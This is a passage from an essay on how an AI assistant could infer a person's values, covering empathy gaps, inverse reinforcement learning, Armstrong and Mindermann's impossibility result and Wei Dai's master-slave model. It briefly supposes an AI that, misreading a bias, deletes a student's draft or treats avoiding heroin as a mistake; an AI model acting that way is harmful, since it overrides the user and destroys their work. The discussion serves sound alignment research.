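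In psychology, a hot-cold empathy gap is a failure to imagine what one will want in another state, where "hot" means hungry, aroused, in pain or feeling some other strong urge or emotion. Read and van Leeuwen distinguish this from the case of Ulysses, who knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens and had his crew tie him to the mast. Better information about the future would help people with an empathy gap, but it would not have changed Ulysses' mind.

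Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, tested how sexual arousal changes people's answers to questions about sex. Thirty-five male students at Berkeley answered on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). The main comparison covers the 24 who answered both in their ordinary state and while masturbating, at least a day apart. When asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know, they averaged 88 in their ordinary state and 69 when aroused. When asked whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no, their average rose from 20 to 45 with arousal. Their beliefs about the risks of unprotected sex hardly changed, so arousal seems to have affected how much the risks mattered to them.

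Ariely and Loewenstein did not observe what the men later did, so they could not tell whether the aroused or the unaroused answers were more accurate. Arousal may also have made the men more willing to admit things, though the answers shifted about as much on questions that few people would find embarrassing.

Later experiments found weaker effects or none. In *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, Imhoff and Schmidt had male and female students listen to erotic or neutral stories, with 84 students in the first experiment and 86 in the second. Those who heard erotic stories reported more willingness to take part in unusual, risky or coercive sex. But this analysis left out 16 people from the first experiment and 19 from the second because their reported arousal didn't match the story they had heard. With everyone included, both effects were weaker and the second was no longer statistically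 significant. These exclusions could exaggerate the effect, because people who won't admit that an erotic story aroused them may be reluctant to admit other things too.

*Love on the Brain*, a thesis with 91 participants, also found a smaller effect than the original. In *Sex, sexual arousal, and sexual decision making*, Crosby, Buss and colleagues (2021) showed 140 people either an erotic film or nature scenes. On a 100-point scale, willingness to use deception or pressure to get sex was 2.7 points lower after the erotic film (95% confidence interval from 7.2 lower to 1.7 higher). This interval rules out increases close to the 15 to 25 points found in the original study, at least for the milder arousal that a film produces. Strong arousal may still change men's answers a lot, but the evidence for an effect that large comes from 24 students.

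Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, used records of catalogue orders for cold-weather items, so their evidence doesn't depend on what people say they would do. They estimate that if the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F lower, the probability that the customer returns the item rises by 3.95%. That would turn a 10% chance of a return into about 10.4%, a small effect for such a large difference in temperature. Returns are still useful evidence, because if a cold day had only reminded customers that they needed a coat, they would have no special reason to send it back.

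*Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* covers more than 40 million vehicle sales and finds that the weather on the day of purchase strongly affects whether people buy convertibles or four-wheel drives. But weather can affect purchases without making people misjudge their future tastes. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* finds that people buy more air conditioners on hot days and search less before buying, and models of memory and attention can explain this. Hasty buyers might also return things more often, so even the catalogue returns don't prove that kind of misjudgement.

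### Emotions with an unrelated cause

Hunger is relevant to choosing a snack, but people's emotions can come from something unrelated to the decision they are making. Psychologists call these emotions incidental. For example, someone might still be sad from a film while shopping. If incidental emotions affect what people choose, a procedure for finding people's values would have good reason to correct for them.

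In 2004 Jennifer Lerner, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein showed about 200 people a sad, disgusting or neutral film clip. Some then named a selling price for a set of highlighter pens they had just received, while others chose between the pens and various sums of money. After the neutral clip, owners valued the pens more than choosers did, the usual endowment effect. Disgust lowered both groups' valuations, which Lerner and her colleagues attributed to an urge to get rid of what one has and take in nothing new. Sadness made owners value the pens less and choosers value them more, reversing the endowment effect. They suggested that sad people want to change their circumstances, whether by buying or by selling.

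Later studies support parts of this. In 2008 Cynthia Cryder, Lerner and others reported that sad people offered more for a water bottle, but only 33 people took part. In 2012 Seunghee Han, Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser reported that disgust made people more willing to give up something they owned. Lerner worked on both studies, so neither is an independent replication.

Early experiments on disgust suggested that people condemn wrongdoing more harshly after a bad smell or taste, as one might expect if moral judgements come from quick intuitions. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations. After they corrected for publication bias, the estimate was −0.01.

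Landy and Goodwin's uncorrected results were strongest for tastes and smells. In a 2011 experiment with 57 students, Kendall Eskine and colleagues found harsher moral judgements after a bitter drink than after a sweet or neutral one. In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported that they had repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 samples and found no reliable effect. Moral judgements may still come from intuition, but disgust from an unrelated source seems to have little or no influence on them. An assistant that asks Anna about her colleague therefore probably doesn't need to account for what she has just drunk.

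### The will to live

Passing states matter most when they affect whether someone wants to go on living. In 1999 the psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and his colleagues published a study of 168 cancer patients in palliative care, who repeatedly rated their will to live on a 100-point scale. The typical patient's will to live was fairly steady most of the time, with a median change of under 10 points over every interval examined, although it could also change sharply within half a day. Loewenstein and colleagues cite the study's average fluctuations of 30% over 12 hours and more than 60% over 30 days, but these are averages of each patient's largest swing. Depression, anxiety and breathlessness, which doctors can often relieve, were among the best predictors of the ratings.

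Swings in mood and bodily need matter when a patient asks to stop life-sustaining treatment. Death cannot be undone, and if doctors act on a single request, the patient may die because of a wish they held only at their worst moment. Doctors can guard against this by treating any depression or breathlessness and asking again over several days. But this delay prolongs the suffering of patients whose wish to stop is steady.

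When healthy people write an advance directive, which sets out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide, they have to predict what they would want when sicker. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1988 study that asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer. Only 10% of healthy people said they would, against 42% of cancer patients. Perhaps healthy people don't foresee how much they would value those months. But the study compared different people, and the patients probably also knew more about chemotherapy.

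Studies that follow the same people over time avoid this problem. In one, patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted what their quality of life would be in a year. Those who got a kidney overestimated it, and those who didn't underestimated it. If people also underestimate their future quality of life when they write a directive, they may refuse treatment to avoid a life they would have found bearable.

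### Which state should judge

Suppose Anna decides how to spend $50 on one evening each month, and in a year seven of those evenings are calm and five are stressful. On a calm evening, giving the money away is worth 2 units more to her than dinner. On a stressful one, dinner is worth 4 units more than giving. An assistant that averages over her states finds that giving is worth 0.5 units less than dinner ((7 × 2 − 5 × 4)/12 = −0.5), so it buys dinner every month. If it trusts her calm state, it gives the money away every month. If it trusts whichever state she is in that evening, it gives seven times and buys dinner five times, which is what she already does.

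Averaging takes every state into account and gives a rare extreme little influence. It suits decisions that cover many different evenings, such as whether to buy the vouchers. It seems much worse for a monthly decision, because it overrides Anna's preference on seven calm evenings to satisfy a need for rest that she has on the other five. It also assumes that the assistant can measure her calm and stressed preferences on the same scale. If she found an easier job and had only two stressful evenings a year, the average would become (10 × 2 − 2 × 4)/12 = 1 and the assistant would give every month, although her preferences on each kind of evening had not changed.

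The case for trusting the calm state is that calm people usually find it easier to think about consequences beyond the next hour. Discarding the choices Anna makes under stress would have the same effect as trusting her calm ones. One objection is that calm people underestimate what it is like to be exhausted or in pain, but this might not explain why calm Anna and stressed Anna disagree. When calm, she would predict that dinner's advantage on a stressful evening will be 4(1 − α) − 2α, or 4 − 6α, which is negative only if α is above 2/3. The snack experiment suggests that α is 0.3 to 0.4, at least for hunger. If Anna's α is similar, she knows that dinner will be worth more to her that evening. If she still tells the assistant to give the money away, she is binding her later self, as Ulysses did, and a better forecast would not settle whether she has the right to do that.

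Read and van Leeuwen hold that the preferences people have when the consequences arrive are the ones that should count. This makes sense for dinner, since stressed Anna is the one who enjoys it or goes without. The principle does not always favour the hot state. The consequences of unprotected sex can last for years after the arousal has gone, so in that case a man should listen to his calmer self.

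The principle is less helpful for donations, because they mainly affect strangers and Anna may never notice the effects, whatever state she is in. A stressful day gives her a reason to rest, but the strangers still need the money just as much. An assistant can reasonably treat her stronger desire for dinner under stress as a change in what is good for her, but it is much harder to defend treating her weaker concern for the strangers the same way.

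## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Deciding which of Anna's evenings to trust would be easier if an assistant could tell from her behaviour when she is making a mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method in machine learning, infers what people value from what they do. But it has to assume how people's values lead to their actions, and we can't tell from their actions whether that assumption is right.

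### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function is easy to write for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but much harder to write for scrambling an egg. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed starting from demonstrations instead and searching for a reward function that would explain them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of this approach. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

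Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits more than one reward function. For example, we can assign any number h to each situation, then change the reward at every step by adding the next situation's h (discounted for delay) and subtracting the present one's. Over a whole sequence of steps, these changes cancel except for the h of the starting situation, which the person can't change, so their best plan stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that this ambiguity remains however much data an observer collects in one environment, even if the person is only noisily rational. Rawat and Rust explain that this matters because two reward functions that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. But they also cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards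 up to a constant. So for people who plan in a known way, observing them in more environments can solve the problem.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the observer doesn't know how the person plans. A policy π is what the person does in every possible situation. A reward function R is how much each action is worth to the person in each situation. A planner p is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including any biases and mistakes, so p(R) = π. The observer wants to know R but can at best learn π.

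Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

Let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.
Then p(R) = π.

This planner is an implausible model of a person because it would produce the same actions whatever the person valued. But more plausible planners have the same problem. Suppose the better option on any evening is worth 1 to Anna and the worse one 0. The table gives three accounts of why she donates her $50 on calm evenings and keeps it for dinner on stressful ones.

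| Account | What is better for her | How she chooses | Calm evening | Stressful evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress misleads her | Giving, always | Better option when calm, worse when stressed | Gives | Dines out |
| Her values change | Giving when calm, dinner when stressed | Better option, always | Gives | Dines out |
| Guilt misleads her | Dinner, always | Worse option when calm, better when stressed | Gives | Dines out |

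All three make the same prediction about what she does on any given evening. But an assistant would give every month, carry on as she does now, or buy dinner every month, depending on which one it accepted.

Watching Anna for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if the observer can already predict what she would do in every situation. If she signs a standing order to charity, she may be protecting herself from stress, or guilt may have misled her again. The standing order helps an observer decide between these explanations only if the observer already has a view about what guilt can make people do.

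The assistant has no safe strategy either. Suppose it gives in n of 12 months and chooses dinner in the rest. If giving is always better, it makes 12 − n mistakes, and if dinner is always better, it makes n. These numbers add up to 12, so at least one of them is 6 or more, which is half of the worst possible total. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

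### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute this theory without also refuting general relativity, but this is harmless because the two make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's values can also make the same predictions, but an AI that tries to satisfy those values will act differently depending on which account it accepts.

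Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, known as their Kolmogorov complexity. They then describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy π:

- (p_π, 0): the person values nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- (p_g, R_π): whatever the person does is worth 1 and anything else 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
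- (−p_g, −R_π): whatever the person does is worth −1 and anything else 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest.

Here −p is the planner that flips the sign of the reward function and then runs p, so (−p)(R) = p(−R).

These degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any pair that fits π could be. Running p on R produces π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself, and the degenerate ones add only a few lines of code to it. An account of Anna that most people would accept has to include more, such as which of her acts are mistakes and how bad each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that her policy doesn't contain this information, because people disagree about what is irrational even when they agree about what someone did. They offer this step as a conjecture. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, at first thought an earlier version of the conjecture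 was a strong assumption without enough support, but found their reply convincing.

A further result doesn't need the conjecture. If (p, R) fits a person's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), because

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The second pair needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a correct account of someone's values from its exact opposite.

Two of the accounts of Anna are related in this way. Reversing the signs in the account in which stress misleads her makes dinner always better, so that she picks the worse option when calm and the better one when stressed. This is the account in which guilt misleads her. The account in which her values change is the degenerate pair (p_g, R_π). It may well be right about Anna, but a strong preference for short programs would favour it for everybody. Even mistakes, such as locking oneself out of the house, would then be interpreted as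 what the person wanted.

The argument depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the program "0" produces the correct account of Anna and everything else takes millions of characters. The shortest programs for the same output in any two languages differ in length by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as one likes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign or picking the highest number take little code. If turning any fitting pair into a degenerate one adds at most c to its length, the degenerate pairs are at most c longer than the shortest fitting pair.

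This is a gap in the formal argument, because there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. I don't think it offers much hope, though.

 To design a language in which the correct account of Anna is short, someone would already have to know what she values.

### Assuming that errors are random

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer can't learn from behaviour alone what counts as a value or a mistake, and so has to add premises about this, called normative assumptions. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

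The most common such assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which treats errors as random and so fails when they have a pattern. Suppose that stress really does mislead Anna, and that a new job gives her nine stressful evenings a year and three calm ones. She now dines out nine times and gives three times, so the model puts dinner ahead of giving by ln(9/3)/β, or about 1.10/β, where β is again her reliability. The inferred ranking has reversed even though her values haven't changed, and ten more years of the same behaviour would only raise the probability the model assigns to the reversed ranking.

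*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that covers such cases. Even with unlimited data, a method that assumes Boltzmann rationality is sure to identify the best course of action only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Anna would violate this normative assumption if she had nine stressful evenings.

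A reward function can fit a person's behaviour well without capturing their values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that for any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, there is a reward function that makes it look noisily rational. If the person actually chooses in another way, that reward function may not be theirs.

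Economists use the same formula without assuming any errors. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the random part stands for passing influences on what the person wants, which the person knows about but the observer doesn't. For a single choice, the probabilities are the same whether the random part stands for errors or for these influences, so a computer scientist can call Anna's dinners slips while an economist calls them the right choice for those evenings.

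Post-hoc justification does little direct harm to this method, which ignores what people say about their choices. Hypocrisy is a bigger problem. If Anna usually makes her choices in front of colleagues and gives to impress them, the model will infer that she likes giving and treat the dinners she buys when nobody is watching as noise.

### Putting known biases into the model

If errors have a pattern, one can try to model it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward U at a delay of d counts as U/(1 + kd). Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. When the doughnut is 4 steps away and the café 6, the doughnut counts as 6/5 = 1.2 and the café as 10/7 ≈ 1.4, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut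 shop, the doughnut counts as 6 and the café, now 2 steps away, as 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so the person goes in. Someone who foresees this might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

Evans and colleagues gave their program three trips by one simulated person, who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and reached a café once, by the longer route. A model with only random error inferred a preference for doughnuts. Their model put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59. When they showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café. They take this as support for their model, but the sample is too small to distinguish 54% from an even split.

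The normative assumption is that the undiscounted values are the real ones and impatience is a mistake. Many people would accept this for doughnuts, but the modeller has to choose which biases to include, and for Anna that choice determines which preference counts as real. A model that includes temptation under stress will imply that she really wants to give, while one that includes guilt can imply that she really wants dinner. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a more alarming example. An AI might decide that someone's coffee drinking is a mistake, or that avoiding heroin is a mistake because they would probably want more after trying it.

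A model that assumes the wrong bias can infer values the person doesn't have. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An AI that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they could enjoy writing it again. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite a result that when actions can vary continuously, even tiny errors in the model of behaviour can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards.

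When the modeller knows a person's bias, the bias can help them infer what the person values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two nearby rewards is larger, so their path doesn't show which they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

Hypocrisy can mislead this method too. Someone who sets off towards the café because her colleagues are watching, but always meant to stop for a doughnut, takes the same path as someone who gives in to temptation. After-the-fact justification matters when modellers rely on people's own accounts to decide what is a bias. Evans and colleagues give the example of a smoker who wishes to quit and regrets every cigarette, but an observer usually learns about this regret from what the smoker says.

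### Learning biases from examples

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, to try to avoid choosing a bias in advance. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough, because someone who always maximises R behaves exactly like someone who always minimises −R. So they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what the person values in some of the tasks.

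They tested this on simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network was such an inaccurate planner that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases.

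Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. The behaviour can be arbitrarily bad, as long as the people the network later observes behave like those in the examples. Their method did nearly as well as possible on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, and also worked on simulated robot tasks.

This is progress where someone can supply the correct answers, as with a robot arm that has to reach a given point. For Anna, someone would first have to label examples of people like her according to what they truly valued. The normative assumption is that these labels are right. If they come from people's own explanations, post-hoc justification and hypocrisy damage the method, because the network will learn to reproduce invented reasons and flattering self-descriptions.

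*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a limit on how badly each demonstrator performs instead of labels. It keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss stays within their limit. In Anna's original year of seven calm and five stressful evenings, her loss would be 5 if stress misleads her, 7 if guilt does, and 0 if her values change. A limit of 6 rules out the guilt explanation, and a limit of 4 also rules out stress. No limit can rule out changing values, because under that explanation she never errs. In the year with nine stressful evenings, a limit of 6 would rule out the stress explanation and keep guilt.

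The limit is therefore the normative assumption, and it largely determines which values the method infers. Combining several demonstrators also assumes that they want the same thing, which is reasonable for people teaching a robot one task but not for Anna and her colleague. The method doesn't use anyone's explanations, but whoever sets the limit may use them, and Anna would probably set a low limit for herself if she believes she earned every dinner.

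### Looking inside the person

Two people can act identically for different reasons, and the process that produces their actions might reveal those reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a hand that only four tens could beat and bets against Bob. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and his confidence has persuaded her that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it bets when the chance of winning is high or low.

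This works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents the chance of winning, and brain processes have no labels. The normative assumption is that a particular kind of brain process counts as valuing something. After-the-fact justification and hypocrisy can't easily distort such evidence, unless researchers identify the process by asking people what they value while scanning them. But if separate mental systems produce Anna's praise of giving and her wish for dinner, a scan might find both systems without showing which should prevail.

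People's judgements of each other are another source of normative assumptions. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions, which an AI could adopt. They also cite two studies that show limits to this agreement. In one, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In the other, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

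Anna may be judging hypocritically, since she treats her colleague's dinner as a sign of what he values and her own as recovery from a hard day, though the finding that people are more lenient towards themselves has not replicated well. The assistant could ask people with no stake in the matter to judge instead. But Anna's after-the-fact justification could still mislead them if they hear it first and find it convincing.

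Stuart Armstrong has also suggested using lie detection to learn what people value. He thinks that people carry a model of their own values and use it to interpret others, which is why a false claim about one's values feels like a false claim about a fact. Researchers could train an AI to detect lies about facts they can check, then apply it to what people say about their values. The normative assumption is that both kinds of lie look alike, and that a statement made without lying shows what the person values.

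Such a detector might catch Anna if she only pretended to care about charity. But it would miss sincere mistakes, which are the main problem with after-the-fact justification. People in the face-swapping experiment sounded just as certain about choices they hadn't made as about those they had. The detector would also miss hypocrites who have deceived themselves, because they are sincere too.

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two alignment researchers, propose that people treat feelings such as pleasure and disgust as evidence about their own values, and weigh them much as they weigh other evidence. For example, someone might enjoy a dish, then feel disgusted on hearing that it contains ant larvae. If she knows that she is automatically averse to insects, she may attribute the disgust to that aversion and still believe that the dish is good. Similarly, learning that the sprinklers were on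 makes rain a less likely explanation for a wet pavement.

Wentworth and Lorell say that people reason as if they had real values to discover, but that this doesn't prove they do. Critics objected that any feeling can count either as evidence of a value or as interference, and that two people who classify it differently may have no way to settle who is right. Wentworth replied that a quantity can be useful and meaningful even if no amount of evidence would remove all uncertainty about it. That is true, but the uncertainty in Anna's case could be large. Her relief at dinner may show that she values rest, or it may be only an automatic response to exhaustion. Her satisfaction after giving may show that she values helping people, or it may be relief from guilt.

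The normative assumption is the rule for deciding which feelings to explain away. Justifying a choice afterwards can affect these feelings, since Anna may enjoy her dinner more once she has told herself she earned it. Hypocrisy can too, because her pleasure in giving may come partly from seeing herself as generous, and she could not tell how much from her feelings alone.

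## Whether a person's words or actions show what they value

If neither Anna's behaviour nor her feelings can settle what she values, her assistant has to decide how much to trust what she says. She says giving matters more than eating out, but she still books a table at a restaurant. Some writers think her words are mostly for show and her spending reveals what she wants. Others think what she says on reflection expresses her values and the dinners are lapses.

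### The case for deeds

Economists usually trust actions more than words, because it is easy to say that one cares about something. The economist Bryan Caplan applied this to self-control on the website Econlib (2007). People who spend a lot of time and money on something others disapprove of often say that they want to change. Caplan thinks they say it partly because they are supposed to. He imagines a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks, and who really prefers alcohol to them. Admitting this would horrify people, while saying he was a fool would get him some pity, and he could keep drinking either way. Caplan grants that such talk is partly sincere.

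Later that year, some academics at Yale were about to launch stickK.com, where people sign a contract to lose money if they miss a goal such as losing weight. In another post for Econlib (2007), Caplan predicted that this would remain a niche market, because most alcoholics and obese people don't want to change if it means being unpleasantly sober or hungry. By the time of his follow-up post for Econlib (2014), users had staked about $17 million and the company took credit for 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked. About 340 people smoking 20 a day would smoke that many in a year, so Caplan was right about the size of the market.

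It is less clear that this tells us what people want. One of his readers pointed out that a contract only makes the incentive bigger, without any other help. Suppose a $100 contract would raise a drinker's chance of staying sober from 10% to 30%. He would still expect to lose $70 in return for a 20-point increase in that chance, so he should sign only if being sober is worth more than $350 to him ($70/0.2). If he refuses, he may still want to be sober but doubt that he can manage it. Another reader mentioned Weight Watchers, a large company whose members pay to follow a weight-loss system and step on a scale in front of each other.

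### The case for words

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who was then blogging as Yvain, replied to Caplan in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009). He called Caplan's view the Cynic's Theory of akrasia (weakness of will). He contrasted this with the Naive Theory, which holds that people mean what they say but something stops them from doing it.

Alexander's objection starts from his own procrastination. He never thinks that he loves browsing Reddit and will fool everyone into believing he would rather study. As far as he can tell, he would rather study. A cynic can reply that he is deceiving himself so that he can deceive others better. But Alexander argues that the cynic then agrees with the naive theorist about everything that happens. Both hold that the conscious mind determines what the drinker says and the unconscious mind determines what he does. They disagree only about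 which mind has the drinker's real preferences. The naive theorist wants to stop the unconscious mind from hijacking the drinker's actions, and the cynic wants to stop the conscious mind from sending false signals.

Alexander reduces the dispute to a choice between the conscious and the unconscious mind. He chooses the conscious mind because it can reason, be influenced by morality and have experiences. He sees no reason to care what an unconscious mind wants, since it can do none of these things.

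This gives a good reason to ignore a reflex, but many of the desires that people regret are conscious. A drinker can feel his craving as vividly as his shame, and on a stressful evening Anna knows that she wants dinner. Considered beliefs shouldn't always take priority, either. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but when he gets the chance he can't bring himself to do it. Huck would turn Jim in under a procedure that put his reasoned convictions first.

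### When nobody is watching

Alexander's equivalence holds only if the cynic accepts that people believe what they say. But Caplan's drinker knows that he prefers alcohol and hides that preference, so he should stop trying to change as soon as he has no audience. Alexander offers some evidence that people don't behave this way. He has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, though he admits that readers have only his word for this. He also says that dieters who are alone usually avoid cupcakes, or feel guilty if they eat them.

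Experiments give better evidence, and one studied drinkers like Caplan's. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, offered 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India payments for being sober. Most would give up a substantial amount of money to have these incentives, which makes no sense for someone who only pretends to want sobriety. Drivers randomly assigned to receive the incentives drank less during the day, though no less overall, and their savings rose by 50%. Caplan might answer that the drivers were still trying to impress the researchers.

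Exley and Naecker (2017), in *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, tested whether people commit themselves more when someone else can see it. Stanford students who signed up for a workshop could choose how much of a $15 gift card to lose if they didn't turn up. When the organiser would see their choice, 20 of 31 students put some money at risk, and the average across all 31 was $8.87. When the organiser would not see it, 12 of 29 did, and the average across all 29 was $5.17. With so few students, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Taken at face value, the results suggest that some people make commitments to impress the organiser, and that a good number still make them when the organiser won't see.

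But someone can accept a private commitment without inner conflict. *Who Chooses Commitment?* reports an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. About half of those who took a contract that rewarded going more often also took one that rewarded going less often. Few people can need help both to go more and to go less, so some of those who took both probably misjudged what the contracts were worth. Even if Anna signs a standing order to charity in secret, then, her signature is weaker evidence than it looks.

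Alexander would not expect the standing order to prove much anyway. He argues that low demand for stickK isn't evidence for the cynic's view, because whichever part of the mind controls the drinking presumably also decides whether to sign up. This seems wrong, because temptation is usually weaker when people choose in advance, as it was for the office workers choosing snacks in Amsterdam. Someone with a real conflict should be able to commit themselves in advance at least sometimes, and many people do.

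A cynic who accepts that people are sincere can describe the drinker today just as the Naive Theory does, but may still disagree with it about what he will want in five years. If he wants to be sober only because the wish makes him look better, the wish should fade once it stops doing so, for example if he moves somewhere that people admire heavy drinking. The Naive Theory gives no reason to expect this. Watching him for five years might show why he wanted to be sober, but not whether that wish was his real preference while he had it, so Alexander's argument survives on that point.

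### Wei Dai's two-part model

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, explored what happens when such wishes do fade. He meant the model as a test case for proposals to extract a person's preferences.

The model divides a person into a hidden part, which Dai calls the master, and a conscious part, which he calls the slave. The hidden part wants health, sex, status and power, and these goals never change. It influences the conscious part by giving it pleasure and pain, and by rewriting its goals. The conscious part controls everything the person says and does. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the hidden part has most recently made it want. It doesn't know the hidden part exists, so its interests seem to change for no reason. For example, a number theorist might suddenly feel that abstract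 mathematics is a waste of time and take up politics and philanthropy, because the hidden part has found a better route to status.

Suppose Anna could win a seat on a charity's board. People trust generous candidates, so a hidden part of her makes her care about strangers for their own sake. She gives every month, says truthfully that she wants the seat to help people, and wins it. Once her position is secure, her concern for strangers brings her no more power, so the hidden part replaces it with a passion for wine. She has not lied, and her words and actions have always matched because the hidden part controls both. An assistant that looked for gaps between them would find nothing wrong.

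Dai's model therefore covers a different problem from Alexander's. It explains how a person could keep every resolution and still abandon the values behind them. Dai says it ignores akrasia completely, so it can't explain why Anna breaks a resolution she still holds.

Dai sees three ways to extract preferences from such a person. One is to treat her as a single agent. On this view, the hidden part's goals are her real ones, and her concern for strangers is only a means to them. But the hidden part may not be conscious, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The conscious part also runs her life from day to day and might even escape the hidden part's control. For example, it could build an altruistic AI and switch it on before the hidden part had time to delete the altruism.

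An assistant could instead go by the conscious part alone, as Alexander would. Dai objects that the conscious part's goals keep changing, and thinks it wrong for the assistant's answer to depend on when it asks. If it asks Anna before the board election, it will devote her money to strangers, but if it asks a year later, it will stock her cellar.

The remaining option is a compromise between the two parts. Dai thought this came closest to the view of Robin Hanson, the economist whose writing had inspired the model, but he didn't understand the reason for it. Hanson replied that the conscious part suffers when its goals change without warning, so both parts could gain if it held goals that needed less adjustment. He also saw a drawback, which is that people win allies by professing better values than they have, and someone whose conscious goals were closer to her hidden ones would have to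 be more honest about them. When Dai asked whether the conscious part would owe the hidden part anything if it could take over completely, Hanson said he could hardly imagine such a takeover without redesigning the human mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that there is no master. He argued that evolution left people with a jumble of drives that affect their behaviour without any plan, so there is no hidden agent whose wishes deserve respect. This is the best reply to treating the hidden part's goals as the real ones. Dai answered that he meant the unconscious parts of the mind, not evolution, and that in his model those parts do have steady goals. But even if Yudkowsky is right, a jumble of drives could still wear away Anna's altruism after the election, and the assistant would still have to choose a date.

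Another commenter asked what is wrong with a little randomness, since people fall in love partly by chance and don't value the relationship any less when they think about it. That is a fair point about attachments that last, but Anna's concern for strangers might be gone by the end of the year.

Freezing a person's goals on a chosen date also has a problem. One reader noted that a boy whose conscious goals gained permanent control would want sweets and video games for ever. Someone else replied that, for the boy he himself had been 15 years earlier, growing out of those interests was a disaster close to death. Both seem right, and the model provides no way to tell which changes are growing up and which are corruption.

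### Which desires a person endorses

Perhaps Anna can say so herself. One of Dai's readers imagined a conscious part of a person that strongly objects to having its goals changed, and thought a friendly AI should protect it. Such an objection is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or act on.

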